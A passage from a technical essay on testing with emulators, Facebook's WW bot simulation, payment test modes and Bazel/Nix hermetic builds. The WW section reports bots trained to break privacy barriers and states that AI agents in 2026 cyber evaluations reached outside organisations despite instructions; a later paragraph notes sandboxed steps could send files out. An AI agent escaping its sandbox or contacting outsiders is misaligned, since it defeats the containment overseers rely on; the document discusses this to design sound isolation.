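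Timing faults are hard to test for because the real service's timing varies. The same contract test can pass one day, because Azure finishes deleting a small container before the next request arrives, and fail another day, so engineers may dismiss it as flaky. It would be better to let the test set how long the emulator takes to delete a container, so that a developer can check on every run how the program handles a slow deletion.

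Mazhar and colleagues did not study how emulators or services change over time, so they did not measure drift. LocalStack's developers check Amazon's published specifications for changes every week. These checks can reveal a new parameter or error code, but not a change in behaviour that the specifications never described.

Starliner's clock error doesn't fit in the table because, on Mulholland's account, the simulated rocket was not at fault. A contract test of the simulated rocket could have passed, since the rocket's time was correct once the terminal count began and Starliner read it before then. Even an accurate simulation would not expose this kind of error if the test ended before the effects appeared.

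The emulators also show how much contract tests miss. Their developers already check their work and publish lists of operations they fully support, but 37 of the 94 operations with differences were on those lists. LocalStack's developers use five kinds of check, including tests that compare replies with saved ones, and 22 of its 60 faulty operations had passed all five. The fuzzer found these faults by trying values and sequences the developers hadn't thought to include. Mazhar and colleagues suggest that cloud companies run this kind of comparison whenever they change a service or its emulator.

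The emulator results only weakly support Trenk and Bly's advice that a service's owners should write its fake. Microsoft's own emulator differed from the real service on 32% of operations and the independent company's on 40%, but the two emulators imitate different services, so the comparison is rough. A major cloud provider also told the researchers that its emulators often come from a different team than the service. That team may know little more about the service than an outsider does.

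### Why engineers still use emulators

Developers still use emulators despite these faults. The usual argument is that emulators save money, since cloud companies charge for requests and storage. Mazhar and colleagues measured the cost with Orleans, another Microsoft project, whose 189 Azure tests send more than 120,000 requests. Running them 500 times on the real service cost $74.50, or about 15 cents a run. The researchers consider this a significant expense, but a company could easily afford it. The cost would matter more for more expensive services or for training agents.

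Speed is probably a better argument. With an emulator, a developer can test every small change and fix a mistake soon after making it. If tests run only occasionally on the real service, changes accumulate between runs and it is harder to tell which one caused a failure.

Emulators also give engineers control over failures. *Characterizing and Fixing Silent Data Loss in Spark-on-AWS-Lambda with Open Table Formats* (2026) studies how data can disappear when a data-processing job stops partway through saving it. The researchers had to kill the job at chosen moments. Delays on a real network would have made the timing unpredictable, so they used LocalStack, where they could repeat the experiment many times without risking anyone's data. However, they also used LocalStack to test whether data stayed consistent. Mazhar and colleagues left consistency out of their comparison because they thought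 a local emulator shouldn't be expected to provide it, so results of this kind still need checking on the real cloud.

The strongest support for simulation comes from engineers who checked theirs against the real system. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes how the developers of an Amazon database test it in a deterministic simulation, where they can repeat the same failure exactly. They concentrate on errors and breakdowns, because simulating these takes far less time and fewer resources than producing real ones. After deployment, they cause failures in the running system to see whether it copes as the simulation predicted, and they report that the results agreed well. They also generate millions of database queries and compare the answers with those of an older Amazon database. The developers are judging their own product, but unlike a LocalStack user, they know how the system works and can test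 their simulation against it.

It also helps to use an emulator only for measurements it can support. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) compares two ways of deploying the same banking software, using moto, an emulator of Amazon's services. Moto doesn't reproduce the real services' delays or their limits on how fast a customer may send requests. The paper therefore presents the comparison as its result and warns readers not to treat the measured speeds as Amazon's. Even the comparison could be wrong if the missing delays would affect one version more than the other.

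Mazhar and colleagues built a tool, ET, that uses both the emulator and the cloud. It runs each test on the emulator first and records every request and reply. If the same sequence matched the real service in an earlier run, ET accepts the result. Otherwise it reruns the test on the cloud. ET can also accept the emulator's result for any test that avoids a list of operations known to differ between the emulator and the cloud. Together, the two methods avoided all the cloud requests for one project, about 30% for Orleans and none for DurableTask.

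ET depends on the service staying the same, because a match found before an update may not hold afterward. It also works best when tests send their requests in the same order each time. Agents don't, so ET would save little with them, and recorded traffic suits them badly for the same reason.

*A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model to generate an emulator's code from the cloud company's documentation, within fixed rules meant to keep the code accurate. The model can read the prose descriptions that existing code generators ignore, so it might include more of the permission rules that Azurite and LocalStack miss. It can only guess at behaviour that the documentation leaves out.

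*MIRAGE* (2026) goes further and has the language model itself answer requests in place of the service. The model can draw on recordings of past traffic and, where available, the service's source code. The looser of the paper's two accuracy measures checks that each reply has the right status code and structure, while the stricter one also checks the values. If a customer pays $20 and the model returns a perfectly formatted receipt for $30, the reply passes only the looser check. Checking values over a whole sequence of requests can also reveal lost state, a common problem when language models simulate tools for agents.

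## Tests on live platforms: HBO Max's stray email and Facebook's test bots

On the evening of 17 June 2021, some HBO Max subscribers received an email with the subject line "Integration Test Email #1". According to Next TV's *HBO Max Sends Test Email to Some Subs, Blames Intern*, the body read only "This template is used by integration tests only." Gizmodo Australia reports that about an hour later the company said on Twitter that it had mistakenly sent an empty test email to part of its mailing list, and that "yes, it was the intern."

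The tweet contained no technical explanation. Vumetric's *HBO Max blames mistaken "Integration Test" email on an intern* (2021) traces the email to SendGrid, an email marketing service, and guesses that it was a marketing test. Whatever the intern did, it must have been possible to send the test template from a live mail account to the real list of subscribers. A test list containing only engineers' addresses, or a mail account that accepts messages without delivering them, would have prevented the mistake. The template's warning about its purpose was in the text of the email, so it couldn't prevent the email from being sent.

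The stray email did HBO Max little harm and mostly drew jokes about a new show called Integration Test Email #1. Facebook's engineers planned to take a greater risk on purpose by filling a live social network with programs that would send messages, make friends and try to break the rules.

### Why Facebook used its real code

*WES* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes a scaled-down simulation of Facebook called WW. Its users are bots, but the messages and friend requests they send each other run through the same code on Facebook's servers that handles real people's.

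The more usual method is to write a model of the platform and run simulated users on it. But Facebook's platform had several hundred million lines of code, and its engineers made over 100,000 changes to them every week. A model of it would be an enormous test double that was out of date within days. It would also leave out any bug its developers didn't know about, and those were the bugs Facebook wanted to find. Ahlgren and colleagues add that engineers can act more readily on a problem in the real code than on one in a theoretical model.

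WW therefore reverses the usual arrangement by using the real platform and replacing the people with bots. Ahlgren and colleagues distinguish platform realism, which is how much of the real platform a simulation uses, from end user realism, which is how closely the bots resemble people. WW has platform realism by design, but end user realism takes extra work and isn't always necessary. On Facebook Messenger, bots that only messaged each other regularly revealed some bugs, which showed up as a drop in the number of messages sent.

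Ahlgren and colleagues call faults of this kind social bugs because they arise from interactions between users. An ordinary end-to-end test follows one user through the system, and engineers usually keep test users apart because their interactions make tests flaky. When Facebook analysed its most damaging bugs, as many as 25% were social, and a program could detect that something was wrong in at least 10% of those. Taken at face value, that is about one in forty of the worst bugs, a small share for what the paper describes as the company's most computationally intensive form of testing. Facebook also had other uses in mind for this testing, and at first it concentrated on users who break its rules.

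### Keeping the bots away from real users

In WW, bots and real users share the platform, with barriers between them. Another way to isolate the bots would be to give them a separate copy of the platform, much like Google's hermetic servers.

The main barrier is a layer of code that Ahlgren and colleagues call the mechanism. A bot can only take the actions and see the information that this layer provides, and the layer can also limit how often the bot acts. If the layer has a function for messaging other bots but none for messaging people, no bot can message a person, whatever it learned in training. Facebook also separates the bots' accounts from everyone else's using the platform's own privacy rules, which already stop strangers from seeing each other's photos.

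The restrictions depend on what a bot does. A read-only bot may run on the real social network because it can't change anything there. Writer bots can make changes, so Facebook generates large artificial networks for them. A fully isolated bot on an artificial network can do anything, because nothing it reads or writes affects a real user.

It is easy to mistake an action for an observation. Opening a message, for example, may change a notification to show that somebody has read it. WW therefore treats fetching the message as an action, which happens once, and reading the fetched text as an observation, which a bot can repeat. Trenk and Bly drew a similar distinction between calls that change state and calls that don't, but a mistake there only produced a worse test, whereas a real person might notice a mistake in WW.

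Even if bots can't message people, their activity would distort the company's usage figures, so the platform has to know which accounts are bots. Facebook did this with existing configuration switches and few changes to the production code. Bots could also crash the platform or use up its computing power. The paper describes only reducing this risk, and a shared platform probably can't remove it, since a bot that can't contact anyone can still slow down the servers.

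One of Facebook's planned uses was to train bots to break privacy rules, for example by getting at another bot's private photos. A bot that succeeds has found a fault in one of the barriers between it and real users, which is a good reason to have more than one barrier.

None of these barriers relies on telling the bots to behave, which is the most useful part of the design for anyone who builds agent environments. Training makes a scammer bot better at finding victims, so a barrier that depended on the bot's restraint would get weaker as the bot improved. Unlike these bots, an AI agent can read an instruction to leave outsiders alone, but the instruction doesn't block it from reaching them, and agents in several cyber evaluations reached outside organisations in 2026.

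The mechanism also makes the test less complete. WW's bots call Facebook's internal code libraries directly, without using the screens that people use or sending requests over the web. This is probably faster, but it means the bots can't detect interface faults such as a broken button.

### How the bots behave

The simplest bots choose at random from a list of actions. Others follow fixed rules, imitate examples of human behaviour or learn by trial and reward. In each run, WW creates a community of bots and advances a simulated clock. The bots act in turn while a monitor records the results, until the run reaches its time limit or goal.

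A simulated scam needs at least two bots. The scammer earns a reward for finding suitable targets, and the targets follow rules that make them respond as likely victims would. The engineers look for changes to the product that make the scammer's job harder. They can try one out without editing the platform by adjusting the mechanism, for example to hide likely victims from the scammer. A search program can compare many such changes automatically. Some changes may work even if Facebook can't tell who the scammers are. The search also has to measure the effect on ordinary users, because a change that stops scammers by getting in everyone's way is no use.

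Facebook (2020) also describes a bot that tries to buy guns or drugs. The bot searches, visits pages and sends messages on the platform's real code, so engineers can see whether the platform's safeguards stop it.

### What the paper left unsolved

Ahlgren and colleagues list 15 areas for further research. The hardest problem may be making the bots realistic. Privacy concerns prevent Facebook from freely copying real users' behaviour, and isolation keeps the bots from learning through contact with people. They ask how realistic a bot has to be for a given test and how to measure that. A bot can also be too capable, for instance by acting faster than any human could.

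Scammers also adapt, so a change that defeats today's tricks may not help for long. Ahlgren and colleagues therefore want the bots to keep learning new tricks while the search looks for new defences. They would also like to predict when an improvement in the simulation will carry over to the real platform.

WW can't run faster than the platform's own code. Bots that act too quickly may also cause race conditions, which are faults that depend on which of two operations finishes first. These faults make the tests flaky, and real users might never trigger them.

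*Testing Web Enabled Simulation at Scale Using Metamorphic Testing* (Harman, Ahlgren and colleagues, 2021) reports that about half of all online tests of the simulation were flaky, and that an offline mode reduced this to zero. Realism and repeatability seem to conflict here too, since the live platform's code and social network keep changing. Nobody knows the right outcome of a simulation in advance, so Harman and colleagues used metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between runs instead of a single correct answer. A made-up example of such a relation is that hiding more victims from a scammer should not help the scammer find more of them.

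### What later papers found

In July 2020, Facebook described the project as research-only. The company, now called Meta, has since used the simulation in everyday testing, and two later papers report faults it helped find.

*Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of how the platform handles harmful posts. One bot publishes a post, another reports it, and a third plays the human reviewer and decides what should happen. The test then checks that the platform carries out the decision. In one case, a bot shares a live video, another reports it for unauthorised sales, the reviewer bot chooses "delete", and the video should disappear. A tool called ALPACAS derived these cases automatically from logs of what the platform had done with real reports.

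The tool found bugs in the platform, including faults in initialisation, logging and updates, and the engineers fixed them. It also exposed problems in Meta's testing software. Tuli and colleagues don't say how many bugs it found, and they withhold the details because these could help people who want to cause harm. That's reasonable, but it means outsiders can't judge how serious the bugs were.

From 3 million records, ALPACAS made 2,464 candidate tests, which passed only 31% of the time on average. Meta kept the 39 that passed more than 95% of the time over at least about 50 runs, and these went on to pass 99.84% of the time. Engineers can therefore take a failure in this suite seriously, but Tuli and colleagues acknowledge that the filter also discards tests of the least predictable parts of the platform. It would also discard a test that kept failing because of an old bug, so the 39 tests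 are better at catching new bugs than at finding existing ones.

*Enhancing Testing at Meta with Rich-State Simulated Populations* (Alshahwan, Blasi and colleagues, 2024) does report fault counts. Meta's existing program Sapienz taps and scrolls through the company's apps until something breaks. In a new, empty account, it has no messages to open and no groups to visit. The researchers let WW's bots post, comment and message each other before giving their accounts to Sapienz. They compared these accounts with empty ones on ten successive internal versions of five apps.

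Sapienz found 560 different crashes with the used accounts and 260 with the empty ones, an increase of 115%. It found more crashes in every app, but Facebook's Android app accounted for 266 of the 300 extra crashes. In the other four apps together, the number rose from 140 to 174, or 24%.

Over the ten versions, tests with used accounts found every crash that tests with empty accounts did. On a single version, however, some crashes occurred only with empty accounts, which also reached screens that the app shows only to new users. After enough tests, a bot has opened all its messages and notifications, so Meta retires it after a set number of uses. A simulated shop for training agents would need similar upkeep if earlier attempts used up its stock or filled its order history.

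These results are useful but don't settle the paper's original argument. Sapienz counted crashes while it explored the apps one account at a time, so the figures are not a count of social bugs. Neither study compared the real platform with a model of it. *FAUSTA* (2022) offers some indirect support from WhatsApp, another Meta service. It reports 1,876 reliability faults, 74% of them fixed, from a related system that sends artificial traffic to the app's server code. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) confirms that Meta has deployed social testing, and points out that the right result for one user may contradict the right result for another.

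Meta's employees also use the bots' world, which the company calls the Test Universe. They can take over a bot's account and try out new features among more than 80,000 test users. Over 21,000 employees had done so by August 2023.

### Payment companies' test modes

Few companies can simulate a community of users on their own platform, but many let customers test against a restricted version of their service. Stripe's test keys apply the same principle as WW on a smaller scale. A shop's code runs as usual and sends real requests to Stripe, which processes them without contacting the banks because they carry a test key. Stripe also keeps test and live records apart, so a test product can't be used in a live payment. By default it sends no receipts to customers in test mode, and a similar setting could have prevented HBO Max's stray email.

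| Test | What is real | What is replaced | What prevents harm | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WW's bots | Facebook's back-end code | The users, and the social network for bots that act | The mechanism and the privacy rules | Screens, web requests and real people's reactions |
| Sapienz with used accounts | The apps and the back-end code | The users and their posts | Accounts isolated from real users | Real people's reactions, and anything Sapienz doesn't reach |
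| Stripe's test keys | The shop's code and its requests to Stripe | Card networks and banks | Stripe's servers, which separate test from live | Real delays, heavy traffic and identity checks |

These barriers still depend on people choosing the right mode. A shop that opens with its Stripe test key still in place only fails to take payments, which is less serious than running a test with the live key. Meta added a button that lets employees switch between their personal and test accounts with one click. This made the Test Universe easier to use, but presumably also made it easier to post a test message from the wrong account.

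The separation can be incomplete on the company's side too. Stripe's older test mode shares some settings with live mode, so a change made during a test may affect real payments. Stripe recommends its newer sandboxes, which have their own settings, for new work.

A test mode is also a poor guide to performance. According to Stripe's *Rate limits*, an account can make 100 requests per second in live mode but only 25 in a sandbox, so a shop using a sandbox to prepare for a big sale would hit limits that it wouldn't hit during the sale. Response times differ as well, because a live charge waits for a payment gateway and a test charge doesn't. The payment companies Omise, in *Rate limiting*, and Checkout.com, in *Can I use the sandbox environment for load testing?*, also warn customers against load testing in their test modes. Stripe advises going back to a test double, with the shop replacing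 its calls to Stripe with its own imitation and delaying each reply by as long as real calls have taken.

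## How Bazel isolates a build, and how often the isolation is incomplete

Facebook's barriers keep test bots from affecting people outside the test, whereas a hermetic build needs barriers that keep anything outside the build from affecting its result. Without them, the same source code may produce a working program on one engineer's computer and a broken one on another's, just because the two computers have different compilers (programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run).

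Google released Bazel publicly in 2015, and isolation is one of its main advertised features. Its documentation describes how the isolation should work, and researchers have since recorded which files real Bazel builds read from their host machines.

### From declared inputs to a stored result

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples builds its payment program with Bazel. An engineer writes a file that lists the program's parts and what each part needs. In this case, the file lists two source files, `charge.c` and `refund.c`, and a third-party encryption library.

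Bazel divides the build into steps called actions. According to Bazel's *Remote Caching*, each action has inputs, output names, a command line and environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from the system. One action compiles `charge.c`, another compiles `refund.c`, and a final one joins the results with the library to make the program. Bazel keeps a graph of which actions need another's output. The two compilations can run at the same time, but the joining step has to wait for both. When the engineer edits `charge.c`, Bazel repeats that compilation and the joining step but does not recompile `refund.c`.

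Because the library has to come from the internet, the engineer declares its web address and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing even one byte changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Bazel downloads the library before any action uses it, computes its hash, and stops if it differs from the declared one. Tereshenkov (2026) points out in *Accessing external resources reliably with Bazel* that engineers may leave out the hash, although this is a security risk.

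Bazel then runs each action in a sandbox. It prepares a working directory containing only the declared inputs, runs the command there, and keeps only the declared outputs. If `charge.c` needs a file of currency codes that nobody declared, the compiler won't find it and the build will fail, which exposes the missing declaration. Without the sandbox, the compiler would find the file in the project folder and succeed, but Bazel would have no record that the program depends on it. According to Bazel's documentation, if somebody later changed the currency codes, Bazel would treat the old result as up to date.

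Finally, Bazel stores the action's result under a key, which is a hash. VirtusLab's *6.2.1 How Remote Cache Keys Work*, part of the software company's guide to Bazel, lists what goes into the key: the contents of the declared inputs, the command and its arguments, the environment variables, the output names and some details of the platform. Before running an action, Bazel computes the key and looks for a stored result to reuse. Engineers can share one store, or cache, so once one of them has compiled a file, the others don't have to compile it again.

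### A compiler update that leaves the key unchanged

Sharing results is only safe if the key covers everything that can affect them. Suppose the shop's engineer uses her operating system's compiler without declaring it. On Monday the computer has version 12, which has a bug that makes the program round some prices wrongly. That night, a system update installs version 13, which fixes the bug. She rebuilds the program on Tuesday.

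| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Command (in the key) | `/usr/bin/gcc -c charge.c` | `/usr/bin/gcc -c charge.c` |
| Hash of `charge.c` (in the key) | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| Environment variables (in the key) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Resulting key | 9c07 | 9c07 |
| Compiler on the computer (not in the key) | Version 12 | Version 13 |
| What Bazel does | Compiles the file and stores the result | Returns Monday's result |

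The program still rounds prices wrongly on Tuesday, although the engineer has the corrected compiler. If she also edits `refund.c`, Bazel compiles that file with version 13 and links it with the other file as compiled on Monday, so the shop may charge one amount and refund another. A colleague with version 13 and an empty cache gets a correct program from the same source code and can't reproduce the fault.

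If a developer declares the compiler, Bazel downloads a particular version and treats its files as inputs. A new version changes the cache key, so Bazel compiles the source file again.

jmmv.dev (2025), an engineer's blog, works through a more damaging version of the same problem. The undeclared part is glibc, the standard library that most Linux programs rely on. Developers' computers have version 2.28, while the machines that build releases and the ones that serve customers have 2.17. A developer compiles one component on her own computer, and the result goes into the shared cache. The release machine finds a matching key and puts her component into the finished program, which then fails to start for customers because it needs the newer library. All the tests had passed.

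The scenario is invented, but its writer had recently applied a quick fix for the problem at work by detecting the glibc version and adding it to the declared inputs. Another fix is to accept results only from a central group of build machines, but this fails partway through an upgrade, when only some of those machines have the new library. The blog recommends giving the compiler a declared copy of the library to use instead of the system's. This is the only complete solution, but it is hard to set up.

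### What the sandbox blocks by default

The sandbox would not have caught either mistake. According to Bazel's documentation, sandboxing "doesn't hide the host environment in any way". The working directory contains only declared files, so a command that looks for a file next to its source code won't find it if it is undeclared. But a command can still read an undeclared file by its full path, such as `/usr/bin/gcc`.

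The rest of the protection depends on the operating system.

| Sandbox | Reading host files by full path | Writing outside the working directory | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed unless the engineer blocks it |
| macOS | Mostly allowed | Blocked, except for temporary folders and some caches and logs | Allowed unless the engineer blocks it |
| Basic version for any Unix-like system | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with no means of blocking it |
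| Windows | No sandbox | No sandbox | Allowed, with no means of blocking it |

The macOS entries come from VirtusLab's *5.8.3 macOS Sandboxing Challenges*, which describes Bazel 9, and the Windows entry from VirtusLab's *3.2.6 Hermeticity Settings*.

Bazel silently switches to the basic sandbox when it can't use the Linux sandbox, which relies on features that an ordinary Docker container (a package holding a program and the system files it needs) doesn't permit. Automated builds often run in such containers. An engineer who wants the build to stop with an error instead of switching has to request the Linux sandbox by name. The Linux sandbox also needs the container to have extra privileges, which weaken the container's own isolation.

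Bazel allows network access by default, which is odd for a tool that promises hermetic builds. The default seems to have begun as a workaround. *Allow network access by default, unless a target has a "block-network" tag*, a note on a source code change, attributes the decision to a fault in Linux that slowed sandboxed builds. A later change, *Flag if networking is allowed or denied by default*, let engineers block the network for all actions with one setting, but left access on by default. Both changes came before Bazel 1.0, and the default is the same in version 9.

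Tereshenkov configured Bazel's downloader to refuse all files from a particular server. Bazel then refused to fetch a program's source code from that server. But he also wrote an action that ran `wget`, an ordinary download command, and it fetched a file from the same server, because the downloader's rules apply only to downloads that Bazel makes itself. When he turned off network access in the sandbox, the action failed.

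A build that succeeds with the network off may still depend on the network. Tereshenkov warns that Bazel can return a cached result instead of running the action, which hides the need for a download until somebody builds without the cache.

Some programs also leave the working directory by accident. On most systems, Bazel fills the directory with links to the real files instead of copies. Many JavaScript tools follow a link to the real file and then look for other files beside it, so they end up in the project folder, where they can find undeclared files. *What's wrong with Bazel in 2025*, a blog post, says that JavaScript tools "frequently produce wrong results" for this reason and argues that Bazel should have either a reliable sandbox or no sandbox.

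### Hermetic, deterministic and secure

A build can be hermetic, deterministic or secure without having the other two properties. The earlier example of a sealed server showed that a hermetic build need not be deterministic.

Some compression programs, for instance, split a file among several processor cores, and the exact bytes of the output can depend on which core finishes first, as a reader noted in the comments on LWN's *Git archive generation meets Hyrum's law* (2023). The output always unpacks to the same contents, but its hash may change from one run to the next.

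A build can also be deterministic without being hermetic, as the shop's was for as long as nobody updated the compiler, so determinism is weak evidence of hermeticity. In *The Cost of Downgrading Build Systems*, Ranjan, Alfadel and colleagues (2025) built a series of versions of Kubernetes, a large system for running programs across many machines, each from scratch and again by reusing earlier results. With Bazel, the two builds of each version produced byte-for-byte identical files. But every build ran in the same Docker image, so the compiler and other tools never varied, and a build that used an undeclared tool would still have produced identical files.

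Security requires protection against deliberate harm. If an engineer pins a library that already contains malicious code, its hash ensures that every build includes that same code. The build is hermetic and probably deterministic, but the program is unsafe to run.

A shared cache can also undermine security. EngFlow, which sells build services for Bazel, warns that anyone who can write to the cache can store malicious programs there. Other users would then receive those programs in place of real results, even though their own builds followed the rules about inputs. EngFlow therefore doesn't let users write to the cache by default, and fills it with results from its own sandboxed machines.

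Conversely, a company might build its software on a guarded machine with no internet connection, using whatever compiler is installed. An attacker would find it hard to interfere with the build, but the result would change with the next compiler update.

Bazel's sandbox is mainly a check on correctness, much like Google's limits on small tests. VirtusLab warns that the macOS version is not suitable for running untrusted code.

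### Nix's rule for downloads

Nix, another build tool and package manager, restricts network access more strictly. A build step can access the network only if its author states the hash of its output in advance. When the step finishes, Nix hashes the output and fails the build if the two hashes don't match. Nix's *Content-addressing derivation outputs* calls this "carefully controlled impurity".

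The step can contact any server and run any program while it is connected. Nix doesn't inspect any of this, because the rest of the build uses only the step's output, and the author has already specified what that output must be. A server that sends different files on different days can make the build fail, but it can't change the finished program.

The rule also lets a download move to a new address without causing rebuilds. Nix identifies the output by its contents, so if the source code of glibc moves, the author updates the address and the hash stays the same. Almost every Linux package in Nix's collection depends on glibc, so if the address were part of the output's identity, changing it would force Nix to rebuild nearly all of them, even though the source code was the same.

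Bazel's downloader works much as Nix does when the engineer supplies a hash, but Bazel makes the hash optional and by default lets other actions use the network. An engineer can come close to Nix's rule by supplying every hash and turning off network access in the sandbox.

How well Nix can isolate a build step depends on the operating system and on Nix's settings, and Nix may itself need more privileges to run its build steps with fewer. More importantly, the hash controls only what comes in, so a step with network access could send the engineer's files to a stranger and still produce the expected output. Build scripts rarely do this, but the risk matters for agent sandboxes that allow access to software packages.

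### Seventy projects and their files

Bazel's sandbox leaves large gaps in a build's isolation. *On Build Hermeticity in Bazel-based Build Systems* (Zheng, Adams and Hassan, 2024) examines how hermetic builds are in practice in 70 open-source projects that use Bazel. The researchers built each project on a Linux server while a monitoring program recorded every common file operation, about 150 million in all.

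The researchers then sorted the files by location. A file in the project's own folder or in Bazel's storage counted as hermetic, because Bazel manages both places. Any other file had come from the host, the machine that ran the build. They matched the host files to the Linux packages that had installed them.

None of the 70 projects was completely hermetic. Together they used 11,325 dependency packages, and 2,439 of these (22%) came from the host. The proportion was much higher for tools, which the study defines as packages containing a program that the build ran.

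| | Managed by Bazel | From the host | Share from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries | 8,832 | 1,760 | 17% |
| Tools | 54 | 679 | 93% |
| All packages | 8,886 | 2,439 | 22% |

The median project took 9 tools from the host and none from Bazel. Engineers usually declared the code that went into their programs but not the compilers and utilities that processed it, which is the same mistake as in the rounding example.

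Most of this followed from default settings. Bazel supports each programming language through a set of rules, which determine the compiler or interpreter a project uses unless its engineers choose another. The Python rules used the host's copy of Python by default, and only 1 of the 13 projects that used them had changed this. The Go rules downloaded a fixed version of the Go tools by default, and only 1 of 24 projects had switched to the host's version. Engineers kept the default in 35 of 37 cases, whether or not it was hermetic.

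The samples are small, but the result suggests that the people who write the rules influence hermeticity more than the engineers who use them. Changing one default in the Python rules would probably have improved hermeticity more than asking each team to read the documentation.

Some defaults were only partly hermetic. The Java rules compiled a program with tools Bazel had downloaded but ran and tested it with the host's Java installation. Defaults may have improved since the study. According to VirtusLab's guide, most languages' rules now download their tools, with C and C++ the main exception.

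Only 26 projects had configured any hermetic tools, and none had done so for all of its tools. In 4 of the 26, a tool that Bazel managed still used something from the host. The file-sharing program rtorrent, for example, used a Bazel-managed copy of the build tool CMake, which ran the host's copy of another build tool, Make.

Zheng and colleagues examined 394 host tools that the builds used directly. They found that 71.9% were general Linux utilities such as `tar` and `grep`, which are easy to overlook, and 38.1% were tools for programming languages. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some tools belong to both groups.

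Some teams try to control the host separately, with a Docker container or a configuration file for their automated builds. Of the 70 projects, 20 did this for at least some of the undeclared packages, but 14 of them gave no version numbers. One of those 14 installed its C++ compiler with a command that fetches the current version, so the compiler could change between builds.

None of the projects was fully hermetic, but that is a strict standard. A project fails it by running the host's `grep` once, and `grep` rarely changes in a way that would affect a build. The researchers counted dependencies on the host, not builds that went wrong because of them. They also measured how often the packages changed on two popular automated build services. Over three years on GitHub's service, the libraries that builds used directly had a median of 9 to 11 updates. The tools had a median of 0 or 1, though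 the least stable had as many as 17.

Building on a new computer may be a more immediate problem. The median project needed 12 packages that a standard installation of Debian Linux doesn't include, so the build may fail on a new computer, and Bazel's files won't list what is missing.

The study covered only Linux, which has Bazel's strongest sandbox. Builds on Windows, with no sandbox at all, may well be less hermetic.

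### When GitHub's archives changed

Undeclared tools escape Bazel's checks. In January 2023, many teams had trouble with files that they had declared properly, with hashes.

GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source code, offers two kinds of download. A project's owners can upload a release file, which GitHub stores and serves unchanged. GitHub also offers the source code of any version as a compressed archive. There are too many of these archives to keep permanently, so GitHub creates each one when somebody requests it, deletes it after a while, and creates it again after the next request.

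Many Bazel projects downloaded source archives and pinned their hashes. On 30 January 2023, GitHub updated Git, the program that creates the archives, to a version that used a different built-in compression program by default. The archives still unpacked to the same files, but their compressed bytes were different, and so were their hashes. Bazel compared each new hash with the pinned one and stopped the build. The blog post *How GitHub's upgrade broke Bazel builds* (2023) says the change broke "a huge number" of projects. The change also affected several other package managers.

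GitHub quickly reversed the change. Its notice, *Git archive checksums may change* (2023), said that the company had never guaranteed stable hashes for these archives and that engineers who needed them should use uploaded release files. Bazel's *GitHub Archive Checksum Outage* (2023) says that earlier discussions with GitHub had led Bazel's developers to believe the hashes were stable, and that they had recommended such archives in Bazel's central list of packages.

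GitHub later accepted part of the blame, admitting in *Update on the future stability of source code archives and hashes* that it had not always been clear. It promised to keep the archives' bytes stable for at least a year and to give six months' notice of any later change, but reserved the right to shorten the notice to fix a serious security fault.

The hash check worked as intended, because Bazel can't tell harmless recompression from tampering and should stop in either case. But the teams had pinned a file without keeping their own copy. An engineer can use a hash to recognize the right file, but not to recreate it once the only supplier has stopped providing it. Teams with their own copies could presumably keep building.

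Most of the teams needed only the same source files, but they had pinned a hash of the whole compressed archive. GitHub recommends that anyone who needs only identical contents request the archive by its commit ID, which identifies the files themselves. Engineers who want a hash as a safeguard can pin an uploaded release file, because GitHub stores those.

Files can become unavailable in other ways too. When Tereshenkov built three large open-source projects, the builds downloaded files from more than 20 internet domains. Any of these could go offline, delete an old file or limit downloads. In 2025, the owners of one set of Bazel rules moved or withdrew its public repository. Bazel's own download site failed when its security certificate expired in 2022 and again in 2025, breaking automated builds around the world each time.

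Companies usually deal with this by keeping copies of the files on their own server. Bazel can try that server first and the original address second, or the company can forbid the original address altogether. Some servers save a copy the first time anyone downloads a file, so nobody has to collect everything in advance. Coding benchmarks for agents pin whole containers for similar reasons.

### What hermetic builds cost

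On Linux, the sandbox rarely slows a build by more than a few percent, according to Bazel's documentation. The slowdown can be larger with tools that save their own intermediate results, because the sandbox discards those between actions. Most of the burden is on engineers, who have to declare every dependency, keep the declarations up to date, and work out why a build fails when a declaration is missing.

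Some teams decide Bazel isn't worth it. Alfadel and McIntosh (2024), in *The Classics Never Go Out of Style*, searched 35,102 active open-source projects and found 542 that had adopted Bazel, of which 61 (11.2%) later abandoned it. Those 61 had used Bazel for a median of 638 days, so most had given it a serious trial.

The researchers found explanations for 50 of the 61 decisions to stop using Bazel, and some projects had more than one reason. In 13 projects, Bazel worked badly with the team's other tools or operating systems. Thirteen followed a related project that had already left Bazel. Eleven switched to a build tool made for their own language, 10 found Bazel difficult to maintain, and 7 said it put off outside contributors. In 3 projects the user who needed Bazel had gone, and in 2 Bazel had been an experiment.

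The 11.2% measures dissatisfaction with Bazel as a whole, because none of these reasons is hermeticity itself. Some of the maintenance work comes from declaring dependencies, but a team may also leave because its language now has a good build tool of its own. Go projects abandoned Bazel most often, at 19.4%. One of them, Cortex, left after a new version of Go made Go's own build tool about as fast as Bazel.

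Kubernetes used Bazel for more than four years before it left in February 2021. It had also maintained Go's build tool during that time, so Ranjan and colleagues could compare the two on the same code. Bazel completed full builds in 23 to 39% less time. The gap was larger for small changes on many processor cores, with a median of 1.9 minutes for Bazel and 8.1 for Go's tool. But Bazel used 81 to 351% more memory for full builds. The researchers estimated that its builds would still cost less on a rented machine. Kubernetes apparently gave up speed for easier maintenance, and its engineers had enough experience with both tools to judge. In four other projects that had left Bazel, its speed advantage was smaller, but it still used more memory.

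A team that leaves Bazel may still have some isolation. Go's build tool can also pin a project's dependencies by hash, and a project written almost entirely in one language may need little more. The projects that abandoned Bazel had a median of 92% of their code in one language, compared with 80% for those that kept it.

### Rules for a hermetic build

Whatever tool a team uses, a hermetic build has to follow roughly these rules:

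1. **Declare everything that can change the result.** This includes compilers, small utilities and system libraries as well as source code. Compute the key for stored results from all of it.
2. **Give every step the same environment.** If a step needs an environment variable, write its value in the project's settings. With Bazel, an engineer can instead copy the value from her own computer, but then the same code may build differently on a colleague's.
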